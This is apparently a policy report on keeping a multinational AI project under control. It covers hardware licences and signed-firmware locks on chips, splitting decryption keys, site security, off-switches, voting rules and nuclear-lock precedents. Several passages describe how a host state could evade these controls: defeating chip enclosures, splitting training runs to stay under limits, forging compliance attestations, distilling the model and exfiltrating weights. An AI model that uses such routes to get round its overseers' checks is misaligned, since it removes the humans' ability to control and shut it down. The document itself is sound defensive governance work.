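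A chip has to stop working when its operating licence expires without renewal, because whoever owns the chip controls what reaches it and could block a shutdown command. The length of the licence limits how long a host could use a site after seizing it. Weekly licences would allow up to seven days. Hourly licences would cut this to an hour, but any fault in the licensing system that lasted longer than that would shut down everybody's work.

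In one RAND design, a chip drops to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires. That would ruin a large training run, but a site with 300,000 chips would still have the equivalent of 3,000, and Moonshot's recommended minimum for serving Kimi K3 is 64. A licence meant to stop a host from using the model would therefore have to stop the chips completely.

The shared project would probably benefit most from combining a binding rule on which models and software the chips may run with short-term licences that several members must sign. A region lock adds little once a site is in its agreed location.

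### Running a model that nobody can copy

Petrie and colleagues call the most relevant of these binding rules *controlled deployment*. The chips that train a model encrypt its weights before the weights leave the enclosure, using the public keys of specific other flexHEG chips. Only those chips can decrypt them, and only inside their own enclosures while the required safeguards are running. Users can send requests and get answers, but they never have access to the weights.

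The members could approve the weights, the surrounding software and the program that checks approvals as a single package. The guarantee processor would compute a digital fingerprint of the package and compare it with the signed list. If a host replaced the program that checks approvals, the fingerprint would change and the package would not run. Retraining changes the weights, so a retrained model would not run either until the members had signed it. A member that controls the building but has not defeated the chips would therefore find it much harder to remove the trained refusal.

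The design would need some changes for a joint project. Petrie and colleagues mainly want to let a leading developer share its model with another state, which could then use it in private and be sure that nobody would take it away. The founders would instead need to see suspicious requests and be able to withdraw permission. They would have to include in the package a program that sends logs to every member, and let the permission expire.

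Controlled deployment also leaves the model's answers unprotected. A member could collect many of them and use them to train a separate model to imitate the original, a technique called *distillation*. The imitation would probably be weaker, but none of the joint rules would apply to it.

### What a chip can measure

Thousands of chips may contribute to one model, so counting its operations requires a way to avoid counting the same work twice. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does another 1,000 and sends its result back. If each chip kept only a running total, B's total would be 3,000, and A would add that to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, although the two had done only 3,000 between them. Petrie and Aarne propose sending the data with a log that lists each chip's count separately. For a million chips, the log would be about 30 megabytes, which is tiny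 compared with the data they normally exchange.

A member could also try to hide a large training run by splitting it into smaller ones. It would stop each one just below the limit, save the half-trained model, and load it again later disguised as ordinary data. The chips could slow this down by accepting large amounts of outside data only after a delay. If they stopped every run at 10^26 operations and imposed a three-month wait, reaching 10^27 would take at least 30 months.

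Chips could therefore enforce the limit on training in Forethought's draft treaty fairly well. Ordinary use is much harder to police. A model does roughly two operations per active parameter for each *token*, or word fragment, that it handles. If a model with 100 billion active parameters handled a million tokens while breaking into the port operator's network, it would use about

2 × 10^11 × 10^6 = 2 × 10^17 operations.

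This is five billion times less than the training limit. A limit low enough to stop the break-in would stop nearly all other work too.

The chip could still check that it was running an approved model, but not whether the port had hired someone to test its security. Aarne and Petrie think a chip might detect some dangerous kinds of biological data with fairly simple tests. They do not expect any rule set to detect malicious use in general, because whether a use is malicious usually depends on what people do with the results.

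Someone else could supply the missing context, for example if the chips ran cyber tools only when the members had signed an approval. The guarantee processor could check that the approval was genuine, but it could not easily determine whether the model was attacking the approved port or another one. The members would still depend on the model to check that its work matched the approval.

### How far the hardware has got

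*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling the use of AI chips and rated how close each was to working. The mechanisms that would matter most to an international treaty were generally the least developed.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Physical inspection of data centres | Usable now |
| Software checks on a chip's location | Near-term |
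| Counting operations on the chip | Needs research and development |
| FlexHEG-style proof of what a chip has run | Needs research and development |
| Hardware off-switches | Needs research and development |
| Training runs that need several parties' signatures | Speculative |

Ansari gave the lowest rating to the mechanism closest to the joint rule and found no prototype of it. Checking several signatures is easier than deciding who holds the keys, what happens when a government doesn't answer, and how to add approvals without slowing down the work. Ansari based the ratings on published research, so chip makers or intelligence agencies may have got further in secret.

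Some of the parts already exist. Nvidia's H100 has secret keys fused into it at the factory, accepts only signed firmware, and can attest to its own configuration. But Nvidia designed these features to protect customers who share a cloud service, and they do little to stop a physical attack by the chip's owner. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of flexHEG is feasible, but they say early versions may have to compromise on security.

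The timetable is discouraging. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne set a target of deploying the hardware at large scale by 2027, in time for the big data centres that companies were planning. But they estimated that new chips with the hardware built in would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips from frontier development, counting from when a manufacturer started serious work. On that estimate, if a manufacturer started in December 2026, the new chips would displace the older ones between the middle of 2030 and late 2034. Adding a guarantee processor to existing servers would be quicker, but an attacker might find it easier to separate from the chip.

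Ansari similarly estimates six to eight years or more, and worries that this may be too long. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, which gives governments a chance to insist on new hardware. Ansari thinks this advantage could fade by about 2032 on a pessimistic view or 2036 on an optimistic one. A project that started before then would have to rely mostly on inspections and guarded buildings, supplemented by today's limited attestation.

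### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

Location checks will probably arrive much sooner. A trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, so if the reply comes back within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres. This usually shows which country the chip is in, and a closer server can give a more precise result. Ansari cites an estimate that such a system could run on several dozen servers and would cost less than a million dollars over several years.

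The US Congress is considering whether to require something like this. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, is meant to stop people from smuggling advanced AI chips into China. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would give the government a year to require a security mechanism on chips sent to foreign countries or moved within them. The Commerce Department could choose periodic inspections instead of timed signals, but Rehman objects that owners who know when the inspectors are coming can move the evidence.

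In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia, a member, apparently disagreed in private. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster told MIT Technology Review that the reaction of Nvidia's representatives was "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster is a cosponsor of the bill, and Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. But his account fits Ansari's view that software checks are close to ready.

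In mid-November senators were considering adding three chip-security bills, including the Act, to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of bills that would tighten restrictions on chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). That improved the prospects for chip measures in general, but Congress had not yet settled the final text.

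Even if it passes, the Act would do little to protect a shared AI system. It covers only chips outside the United States, so it would not apply to the half of the project's computing power that Forethought wants to put inside the country. A host that seized a data centre could leave the chips where they were, and they would still pass their location checks while running whatever the host wanted. Location checks would mainly help the members notice chips being moved to a secret site.

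### A host with time and spare chips

A host can legally keep the project's chips in its own buildings for years, and its laboratories can practise attacks on identical ones. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, but they can't say how much this would cost per chip. When they wrote, only four devices on sale had the highest rating under the main American standard for this kind of protection. All four were small security processors, which are much easier to seal and cool than AI chips.

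Ansari argues that the protection does not need to be perfect, because even a state would struggle to open and alter thousands of chips one at a time, and it would leave traces that inspectors could find. Ansari sees a greater danger that a state could tamper with the design or the factory and weaken a whole production run. Aarne and Petrie suggest several defences, including having rival blocs build parts of each other's protection.

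This argument works well for large training runs, where a member would need to defeat a huge number of chips, but not for protecting the weights. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that an attacker might need to defeat only one device to get a powerful model out. The member could then run the model on ordinary chips, and finding the damaged enclosure a month later would not undo the leak.

Their proposal for testing new chips shows how large the difference is. They suggest examining a random sample of one in every thousand. If a state had altered 1,000 chips, the chance that the sample would include at least one would be

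1 − (1 − 0.001)^1000 ≈ 0.63,

or 63%. If it had altered only eight, enough for one server, the chance would be about 0.8%. To get back to similar odds, the inspectors would have to examine roughly one chip in eight, and the most thorough tests are expensive.

A member may also have chips that were never part of the scheme. Millions of existing AI chips lack guarantee processors, and powerful gaming chips can do much of the same work. Aarne and Petrie propose a census of existing AI chips. They think it would find nearly all of them, because a few large companies own most of the supply. But a government could press companies on its territory to falsify their records, or report some chips as lost and move them to a secret site.

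They accept that some chips will escape control, but argue that these would be too few to train a frontier model, and that criminals or terrorists who got hold of them would not have such a model's weights. A determined member that had already defeated a single enclosure might well have the weights. It could also download an open model such as Kimi K3 and run it on unregistered chips, where the joint rule would not apply.

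### When the rule binds everyone except the cheat

Aarne and Petrie warn that binding rules could fail in a particularly dangerous way. Suppose one member secretly finds a flaw that lets it remove the rules from a very large number of its chips at once. It can then train and run whatever it likes, while the other eight members' chips still enforce the rules. If the others discover the flaw and write new firmware to repair it, that firmware needs all nine signatures, so the cheating member can block the repair by refusing to sign.

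The other members would also need the cheating member's signature to loosen the rules on their own chips. They could extend the existing firmware, but this would only keep them bound by its rules. If a majority could not extend it, they would be worse off, because the cheating member could let the firmware expire and shut down everyone's chips but its own. Aarne and Petrie think the possibility of such a failure could be enough to make binding rules unacceptable to important states. If it happened, the others might take drastic action to stop one state from gaining so much power.

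Mainly for this reason, they think an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable. If one member stopped complying, the others could stop immediately too, because their chips would not prevent it. They make an exception for cases where a brief violation could do decisive harm, but in April 2025 they did not find that very plausible. They were thinking mainly of a race between rival powers to develop AI. A joint project also needs protection against individual acts, since a member could copy the weights or attack a port long before the freedom to retaliate helped the others.

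The members could reduce the danger by requiring fewer signatures for some updates, which the flexHEG design allows. For instance, any eight of the nine might be able to approve a security repair. But eight governments could then disguise a new restriction on the ninth as a repair, and a member that already controlled its chips would not install a real one. It might be more useful to let any eight members temporarily release their own chips from the rules if the ninth bypassed the rules. That would keep the ninth from being the only unrestricted member, but it would suspend the agreement for everyone.

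The other members would have to discover the breach before they could do any of this. A member that had extracted the secret keys from its chips could keep using them to sign statements that it was obeying the rules.

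## Dividing custody of the weights, sites and off-switches

A member needs physical access to a chip to extract its keys, and it can't use a stolen copy of the weights unless it can decrypt them. The members therefore have to decide who holds the decryption keys, where the machines are located, who guards and staffs them, who can switch them off, and who votes on changes. The Intelsat for AGI plan specifies most of these arrangements, though some of them weaken others.

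### Splitting a decryption key

The members can encrypt the whole weights file with one short key and divide the key among themselves, instead of dividing the weights. Every member can then keep a full encrypted copy, so the others still have theirs after a fire or a seizure at one site.

If the key were simply cut into nine pieces, losing one would make the other eight useless, and each piece would reveal a ninth of the key. *Threshold secret sharing*, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, avoids both problems. It relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line, while many lines pass through a single point.

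Suppose the secret is 5, and any two of three members should be able to recover it. All the arithmetic is modulo 11, which means dividing each result by 11 and keeping only the remainder. A device picks a random slope, say 3, and uses the line

y = 5 + 3x (mod 11).

The secret is the line's height at x = 0. The heights at x = 1, 2 and 3 are 8, 11 and 14. Reduced modulo 11, these become 8, 0 and 3, which go to Members 1, 2 and 3 respectively.

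If members 1 and 2 combine their shares, they can see that the line falls by 8 between x = 1 and x = 2, which modulo 11 is the same as rising by 3. Stepping back from x = 1 to x = 0 gives the secret, 8 − 3 = 5. Member 1 alone knows only that the line has height 8 at x = 1. A secret of 0 would fit that with a slope of 8, a secret of 1 with a slope of 7, and so on for all eleven possible secrets. One share therefore reveals nothing about the secret, however much computing power its holder has.

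For a six-of-nine rule, the device uses a curve with five random coefficients instead of a line with one. Six points determine the curve, while five leave every secret equally possible. Real systems use a very large prime number in place of 11.

### The six-of-nine rule

In Forethought's plan, decrypting the weights requires the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine, with each member counted equally. The United States would need five others, so the Five Eyes partners together would be one share short. Any four members can block decryption. But any six of the other eight can decrypt the weights without the United States, which might object after paying for just over half the project.

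Suppose each member agrees to a request with an independent probability of 0.9. The chance that at least six of the nine agree is

Σ (k = 6 to 9) C(9, k) × 0.9^k × 0.1^(9−k) ≈ 0.99,

where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k members from nine. If all nine had to agree, the chance would be 0.9^9, or about 39%. A unanimous rule would therefore block most requests even though each government was usually willing. Real governments influence each other, so refusals would tend to come in groups and six of nine would fail more often than 1% of the time.

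The members would also have to take care over how they handle the key:

- Whoever generates the key knows it. The members can avoid this by generating it jointly, with each contributing a random part from its own device, so that no device ever holds the whole key.
- Once six members combine their shares on a computer, that computer has the key and doesn't need to ask again. The members should encrypt the weights with a new key after each use, or their first approval could become permanent.
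- The weights exist in readable form before anyone encrypts them, at the site that trained them. If that site is in the United States, dividing the key afterwards gives the other founders no assurance that nobody kept a copy.

### Running the model exposes the weights

To answer a request, the chips need full access to the model's weights, inputs and outputs, according to Anthropic's paper on confidential inference (running a model without exposing it or its users' data). Divided keys therefore protect a model only while it is in storage. The project would want to use its model every day, so six members would approve decryption at deployment, and the weights might then stay readable in the chips' memory for months. A host that seized the running site could find the complete weights there without needing anyone's share of the key.

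This is the main weakness of divided custody. The members could try to remove it by splitting the running model across several countries, by computing on weights that stay encrypted, or by relying on protected chips.

#### Spreading the model across countries

A large language model consists of many layers that run in order. The members could put the first third of the layers in Virginia, the next in Amsterdam and the last in Tokyo, and pass the intermediate results from site to site. A host that seized its own site would get only a third of the model. It could try to train replacements for the missing layers, but that would take far more work than copying a file.

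The distance between the sites would slow the model down. Each new token depends on the one before, so the signal has to travel around the whole loop for every token. The loop is about 26,000 kilometres long, and light in optical fibre covers about 200,000 kilometres a second, so each token would take at least 130 milliseconds. One conversation could produce at most seven or eight tokens a second. A person reading the answer might not mind, but an AI agent would need about a day and a half to write a million tokens. The sites could handle many conversations at once, so their total output would suffer less.

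Dividing the model between neighbouring countries would greatly reduce the delay. A loop of roughly 1,400 kilometres through London, Amsterdam and Frankfurt adds only about 7 milliseconds per token. Three founders could therefore run a divided model at a useful speed, if the United States accepted having no complete running copy on its soil.

Security specialists would object to the connections between the sites. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026), a draft standard for protecting models against the most capable states, requires each group of machines with direct access to the weights to be in a single building, with a physical limit on how much data can leave it. But a divided model needs fast links. If each token's intermediate result took up 20 kilobytes and the sites handled 10,000 tokens a second, each link would carry 200 megabytes a second. Someone who gained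 control of one could send out a third of Kimi K3 in about 43 minutes. The draft also leaves open whether anyone can secure long-distance links against a state at all.

#### Calculating on encrypted weights

*Homomorphic encryption* lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. In principle the host could run the model and never see its weights. The answers would be encrypted too, so the members would have to decrypt them together, which would give them a say over every answer.

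Anthropic judges that encrypted calculation is not yet mature enough for AI at the scale and speed required. Its computing overhead would have to fall a long way before a state could rely on it. Even if it were only a thousand times slower than ordinary calculation, doing the work of the 64 chips that Moonshot recommends for serving Kimi K3 would take 64,000 chips.

#### Relying on protected chips

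Chips that decrypt the weights only inside a sealed enclosure would slow the model down much less, but the members could not buy them in the form they need. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the server's main processor to isolate their memory and verify their code. Present chips are also open to physical attack, and they don't stop someone from leaking data by combining several permitted operations. Thiergart and colleagues advise buyers to press for better features while the manufacturer is still designing the chip.

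For the next few years, the members should assume that a host with enough time can read the weights of any model running on its territory. Their choice of site therefore matters more than how they divide the key.

### Choosing the sites

Forethought would put half the computing power in the United States, partly because electricity is generally cheaper there and partly to make the plan attractive to Washington. An even split limits training, since a host that seized its half would have only half the chips for its next model. But it does little to limit use, because a single rack can run the current model, and either host could do so alone if both halves hold the weights.

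The members could decide separately where to put the chips and where to put the readable weights. For example, the American sites might run models for ordinary civilian work, while the model with the strongest cyber skills ran only in a smaller country. A small host would be less able to resist the other eight members, but also less able to protect the site from an outside attack, and the United States might not want to depend on it in a crisis.

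The United States has faced the same problem as an owner of data centres abroad. In May 2025 President Trump announced agreements to build frontier sites in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* argues that the location, ownership, workloads and host country of such centres create security risks that ordinary commercial planning misses. In a joint project, the other eight founders would have the same reasons to worry about sites in the United States.

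Wherever the sites are, the size of the weights gives the members one useful defence. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the policy research institute IAPS, points out that nobody can memorise a terabyte-scale file or pass it on in conversation. A physical limit on outgoing data could also make theft over the network very slow. Copying out Kimi K3 over a line limited to one megabit a second would take 144 days instead of 21 minutes. The same line could still serve a large number of users, since it could carry about 30,000 tokens of plain text a second.

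The experts RAND interviewed for its 2024 report on securing weights disagreed sharply about such limits. Some called them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. The limits are harder on work with images and video, which need far more capacity than text. They also work much better against hackers and dishonest employees than against a host state, whose troops could carry the drives out of the building.

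### Guards, staff and security levels

RAND's 2024 report also defined five *security levels*, which many people now use to describe how well a developer protects its weights.

| Level | Attacks the system should withstand | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | None specified |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | None specified |
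| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Two |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state groups | Four |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Eight |

In 2024 RAND concluded that SL5 was not yet possible. Thiergart and colleagues belong to a task force that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) argued that builders could already use proven technology to construct SL5 sites for running finished models. Its design divides the system into strictly separated parts, uses links that can physically carry data in only one direction, and relies on mathematical proofs that key components behave as intended.

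Such a site has limited connections, fixed software and few visitors, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It wouldn't suit a general service with millions of users. A joint project could still keep its most dangerous model at such a site and run a weaker model elsewhere for everyday work.

The levels assume an opponent somewhat different from a determined host. For SL5, Thiergart and colleagues describe an operation equivalent to 1,000 people with years to work, up to a billion dollars, and expertise well ahead of published research. A host could have all of that plus legal control of the site. RAND's 2024 report warns that protecting weights is significantly harder in countries whose intelligence services have used state power for operations on their own soil. Its list of 38 attack methods includes a military takeover, but reaching SL5 would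 not enable a company's guards to defeat an army.

Good staffing rules are still useful, because a host would probably prefer a quiet theft to a public seizure. The draft SL5 standard requires two people to authorise critical operations on protected models. It also requires anyone who enters the most sensitive areas without an escort to hold the highest clearance and have a second person present. In a joint project, the two people should come from different members, and neither should come from the host. Otherwise one government could order both of them to cooperate.

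Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private companies can vet staff well enough for SL5 without a government's help. But a member that vetted its own citizens could approve an agent it wanted to place inside. The members could let any other member reject a candidate, but a government might then use rejections to keep out a rival's experts.

The founders would also have to agree on how many people could access the weights. Some of RAND's experts wanted a number in the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. With nine founders, even three people each would come to 27.

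### What seals can do

Inspectors could put seals and cameras on the server rooms and watch them from abroad. In North Korea, similar monitoring revealed a breach within days but did not stop the country's nuclear programme. In December 2002 North Korea removed the seals and disabled the cameras that the International Atomic Energy Agency had installed at its Yongbyon nuclear complex, then expelled the inspectors. It announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty the following month and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

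The seals alerted other governments but could do nothing more. Those governments then had almost four years to respond, because North Korea still had to extract plutonium and build a weapon, but they failed to stop it. A host that breaks into a running server room already has a working AI, so an alarm that only informs other governments would come too late.

Seals would be more useful on chips in storage or on a site prepared for a long training run, where a host that broke them would still need weeks or months to gain much. On a running site, the alarm should trigger an automatic response. Opening a sealed door without authorisation could cut power to the chips and erase the local decryption keys before anyone reached the racks. International guards would then need to hold the door for only a few minutes. A false alarm would stop work for a while, but the encrypted copies in other countries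 would survive, and six members could approve a restart.

### Off-switches a host cannot disconnect

Forethought's plan doesn't specify what the founders' off-switches would do, and the possible designs differ greatly.

| Off-switch | How a host could defeat it | What remains at the site if it works |
|---|---|---|
| Command sent from abroad | Cut the cable or block the message | Chips and weights |
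| Permission that expires unless members renew it | Bypass the mechanism that checks the permission | Chips and encrypted weights |
| Cutting the electricity | Bring generators | Chips and encrypted weights |
| Erasing keys and memory | Disable the erasing device first | Chips and unreadable files |
| Destroying the chips | Disable the destructive device first | Neither working chips nor readable weights |

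Like a chip with an operating licence, the site should shut down when it stops receiving messages from the members. If the host cut the cable to avoid a shutdown, it would then cause one.

Cutting the electricity would stop a huge training run, because few hosts could quickly replace hundreds of megawatts. It would be much less effective at stopping a host from using a finished model, because 64 Nvidia B200 chips draw at most about 77 kilowatts, which a diesel generator on a trailer can supply. Losing power clears the weights from ordinary chip memory, but the host could load them again if it still had the keys. The switch should therefore also erase the keys, and other members' engineers would need to inspect it regularly to check that the host had not disabled it.

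#### Preventing wrongful use

If each of the nine leaders can stop the system alone, mistakes and threats add up. Suppose each has an independent 1% chance per year of using the switch wrongly. The chance of at least one wrongful shutdown in a year would be

1 − 0.99^9 ≈ 0.086,

or 8.6%. If two leaders had to act together, it would fall to about 0.3%. But then a member that spotted a seizure at three in the morning would have to persuade another government before it could do anything.

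The members could instead let one government stop the system and require six to restart it. A leader who saw something alarming could act at once, and if the alarm was false, the others could restart the system within hours. To discourage repeated abuse, a member might lose its off-switch for a month whenever six others restarted the system over its objection. It would have to keep its share of the key, because otherwise six members could strip the other three of their powers one at a time.

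People inside the building should also have an off-switch, since they would probably see a seizure first. In her design for an AGI project run by the US government alone, Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that both technical staff and leaders be able to trigger an emergency pause. In a joint project, at least one person from outside the host country would need to be on duty at all times.

#### The American kill-switch bill

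A bill now before the US Congress takes the opposite approach and would give one national department control of the off-switch. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would require large AI companies to keep the ability to stop their models, cut off users and shut the systems down. If an incident occurred, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

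The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The Secretary would have five days to decide, and silence would count as a refusal. After that the company could go to court. Defying an order could cost it up to $20 million a day.

According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee at the end of November. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

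The bill would give shutdown power to the wrong party in a joint project. If the project hired a large American developer, the bill could let the United States shut down a model that nine countries shared, while the other eight gained no similar power. The incidents that trigger an order mostly involve an AI system acting against its operator's intentions, such as resisting a shutdown or causing at least ten deaths by unintended behaviour. If a government deliberately used the model for a cyber attack, the model would be doing what its operator intended. The government's own department would then have no clear trigger for an order and little inclination to issue one, and nobody could fine that government $20 million a day.

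The bill also requires a company to preserve the weights after a shutdown. This makes sense for investigating an accident, but in a joint project it could leave the host with a readable copy just when its partners had lost confidence in it. The project should preserve the weights only in encrypted form, under the divided key.

Some of its procedures would be worth copying. The department would have to consider milder measures, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its capabilities or returning to an earlier version. It would also have to verify through an audit or inspection that a company had carried out an order. A joint project would need the same milder measures, because leaders who could only shut everything down might hesitate to respond to a small breach.

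### Who can outvote whom

Forethought's plan allocates votes according to equity. The United States gets 52%, the other eight founders share 15%, and countries in good standing share 10%. Later members can buy the remaining 23% in stages. Companies may buy equity but get no votes. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes rather than the simple majority that the United States already has.

That threshold protects the other founders less than it seems to. If companies bought the whole 23%, only 77 percentage points of equity would carry votes, and the American share of the vote would be

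52 / 77 ≈ 67.5%.

This is above two-thirds, so the United States could make major decisions alone. The sum is calculated from the plan's figures and does not appear in the plan. Companies would need to hold at least 22 of the 23 points for the United States to have this power. More simply, the United States would also have it if unsold equity carries no votes, because it would then start with 67.5% of the votes before anyone had bought a share. The plan also leaves unclear whether countries in good standing can vote with their 10% if they have not joined. If they can't, the American share would begin at 52/67, or about 78%.

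The proposal's summary guards against this by also requiring two-thirds of the founding members to agree to major decisions, so the United States would have to persuade at least five others. The draft treaty in the appendix omits this requirement, so adopting it as written could let one government make every major decision alone.

Even with the safeguard, the United States could veto every major decision, because the others can never reach two-thirds without it. The draft counts enforcement as a major decision, so if the United States seized a data centre, the other founders would need its vote before they could formally enforce the rules against it. They could respond in time only if the treaty let them use their off-switches and withhold their keys without a vote.

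The smaller founders might not have seats on the board, which is open only to countries with more than 1% of the investment. If the founders divided the 15% into eight equal shares, each would have almost 1.9%, but if they divided it by the size of their economies, New Zealand would fall well below the threshold. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, Intelsat members' votes depended on how much they used the satellite system, but COMSAT, a private American company, managed it for the first 15 years. A similar arrangement for AI would give a company under the main host's law daily control of the sites.

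Treaty amendments are also major decisions. With 67.5% of the votes and no requirement for the founders' consent, the United States could repeal the six-of-nine rule for decryption. The existing key would still need six shares, because that requirement is built into its mathematics. But the project would create a new key for its next model, and the amended treaty could let the United States hold all of it. To prevent this, the treaty would have to require the consent of six founders for any change to the keys, the off-switches or the amendment rule.

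## How locks and custody held for nuclear weapons on other states' soil

The closest precedents for sharing an AI system under divided keys come from nuclear weapons. The United States has kept warheads on its allies' territory since the 1950s while trying to keep sole control over their use. The Soviet Union split the authority to launch among three of its own officials. After it collapsed, more than a thousand warheads remained in Ukraine, which did not have the codes.

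### American warheads with allied forces

In 1958 Congress loosened the law on nuclear cooperation with NATO members. Officials assured Congress that American troops would keep custody of the weapons, but the Defense Department went further than Congress expected. James Ramey, in *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy*, complained that the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw nuclear weapons for Congress, officially learned of the "two-key" system for Thor and Jupiter missiles only after asking. An American officer held one key and the ally's crew held the other, but the American warhead was already on a missile the ally owned. Ramey thought this gave the United States joint custody at most.

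Members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured NATO bases in late 1960. In a closed session two years later, the committee's chairman, Chet Holifield, called the arrangements there "just a token custody" (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1962). Allied aircraft stood on runways with American nuclear weapons aboard, and the Defense Department had left much of the weapons' security to the host country. One base relied on commercial and local telephone lines to reach the supreme commander in Paris. Holifield worried about a "Colonel's Revolt", in which allied officers would seize the weapons.

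Holifield also thought the United States had to plan for future governments. Gunmen had recently put seven bullets through the car of the French president, Charles de Gaulle, and Holifield did not know who might come to power after him.

The public heard a more reassuring account. In March 1962 a British minister, Joseph Godber, told Parliament that the warheads remained in the "constant physical custody" of American troops (Hansard, 1962). When a member asked whether German officers could seize them, he said there was no question of it. Holifield agreed that security had improved greatly since his tour but still believed possession had in effect passed to the allies in some cases.

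A joint AI project could end up in a similar position. Its treaty might give the founders joint custody of a site, but the few foreign staff there might work among the host's guards and depend on the host's telephone network to raise an alarm.

### Locks against a friendly government

John Pender, a State Department lawyer, distinguished custody from control in *Atomic Stockpiles* (July 1961), which officials had been treating as one problem. Custody meant guarding a weapon so that nobody else could get at it, while control meant preventing unauthorised use. A coded lock would provide control, but an ally could still take the weapon. Even so, Pender thought a lock "would probably remove the primary motive for seizure".

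He had reason to think the guards would not be enough, because American custody arrangements were not always designed to deal with seizure by friendly forces. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had noted that the guards could destroy weapons about to fall into enemy hands, but had given no such assurance about weapons an ally might seize.

Pender's argument depends on what the ally wants. A government that hoped to fire a missile during a crisis would gain little by seizing a locked one, but one that wanted its own nuclear arsenal could take the weapon to a laboratory and work on the lock, or remove the nuclear material and build another weapon.

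In 1962 Maxwell Taylor, President Kennedy's military adviser, reported in *Work Being Done on the Permissive Link* that the earliest lock, a simple combination lock developed by the American weapons laboratory Sandia, would give only two to four hours' delay against an intruder who could take a warhead apart. Scientists at the Livermore laboratory were designing a lock that would also resist tampering, including by an ally that had seized a weapon, but it would take several years to perfect and could not be added to existing weapons. Designers of protected AI chips face much the same choice between adding a weak mechanism now and building in a stronger one later.

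Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, set out four possible aims for a lock in a memo attached to the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). In increasing order of difficulty, they were:

1. stopping a mentally disturbed individual;
2. meeting the legal and political requirements for American control;
3. preventing unauthorised use by American or allied forces during a crisis or battle;
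4. making a weapon unusable after an organised group or foreign power had seized it by force.

Wiesner thought that fully achieving the fourth aim required a mechanism that destroyed the weapon when someone tried to bypass the lock. For the time being, he proposed electromechanical locks that needed a numerical code for most bombs and longer-range missiles. Some bombs would instead have a combination lock over the socket for an arming plug, and troops would keep the plug in a safe that could destroy its contents.

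On 6 June 1962 Kennedy signed National Security Action Memorandum 160, which committed the government to buying locks for all nuclear weapons sent to NATO commands, including those with American forces. The locks became known as *permissive action links*, or PALs. According to the National Security Archive, Kennedy and his national security adviser had stopped sending weapons to the European allies until plans for the locks were under way. The administration asked Congress for $23.3 million, and Wiesner expected the work to finish by August 1964.

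Holifield's committee wanted locks where allies might reach the weapons but thought them unnecessary on American ships. General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, warned that a rushed device could leave American forces "disarmed in effect" if an explosion destroyed the headquarters that held the codes. The conflict was between negative control, which prevents unauthorized use, and positive control, which ensures that authorized use remains possible. An AI project's main host would probably make similar arguments for exempting its own sites.

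Wiesner answered that commanders could give the code to the American custodian beside the weapon whenever they needed to. The weapon would then be as ready to fire as before, but no more secure than before, because an ally that captured the custodian might get the code too. The founders of an AI project should therefore be wary of keeping a complete emergency key at a data centre, even if collecting six shares is inconvenient.

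As far as the public record shows, no ally ever tried to seize an American weapon and defeat its lock. The allies relied on the United States for their defence and had little reason to try. The lack of attempts therefore provides little evidence about whether the locks would have stopped a determined host.

### Three briefcases in August 1991

The Soviet Union divided its launch authority more formally. From the early 1980s, under a system called Kazbek, the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff each had a briefcase for sending part of a code. De Andreis and Calogero write that an electronic device checked and combined the president's and defence minister's parts, and a second device added the General Staff chief's part. The complete code went to the commanders of the nuclear forces, whose crews needed further codes before they could fire.

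This was a three-of-three rule, so any one of the officials should have been able to block a launch by withholding his part. On 19 August 1991 a group of senior officials, including Defence Minister Dmitriy Yazov, tried to seize power and confined President Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday home in Crimea. De Andreis and Calogero write that it is "possible" that General Mikhail Moiseyev, the chief of the General Staff, had access to all three briefcases for one or two days. This claim appears in a footnote citing a 1994 article by the analyst A. A. Pikayev, and it is much less certain than the existence of the system.

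If it did happen, one man briefly held the authority the designers had split among three. Nothing suggests he tried to use it, and he would still have needed the commanders and crews to cooperate.

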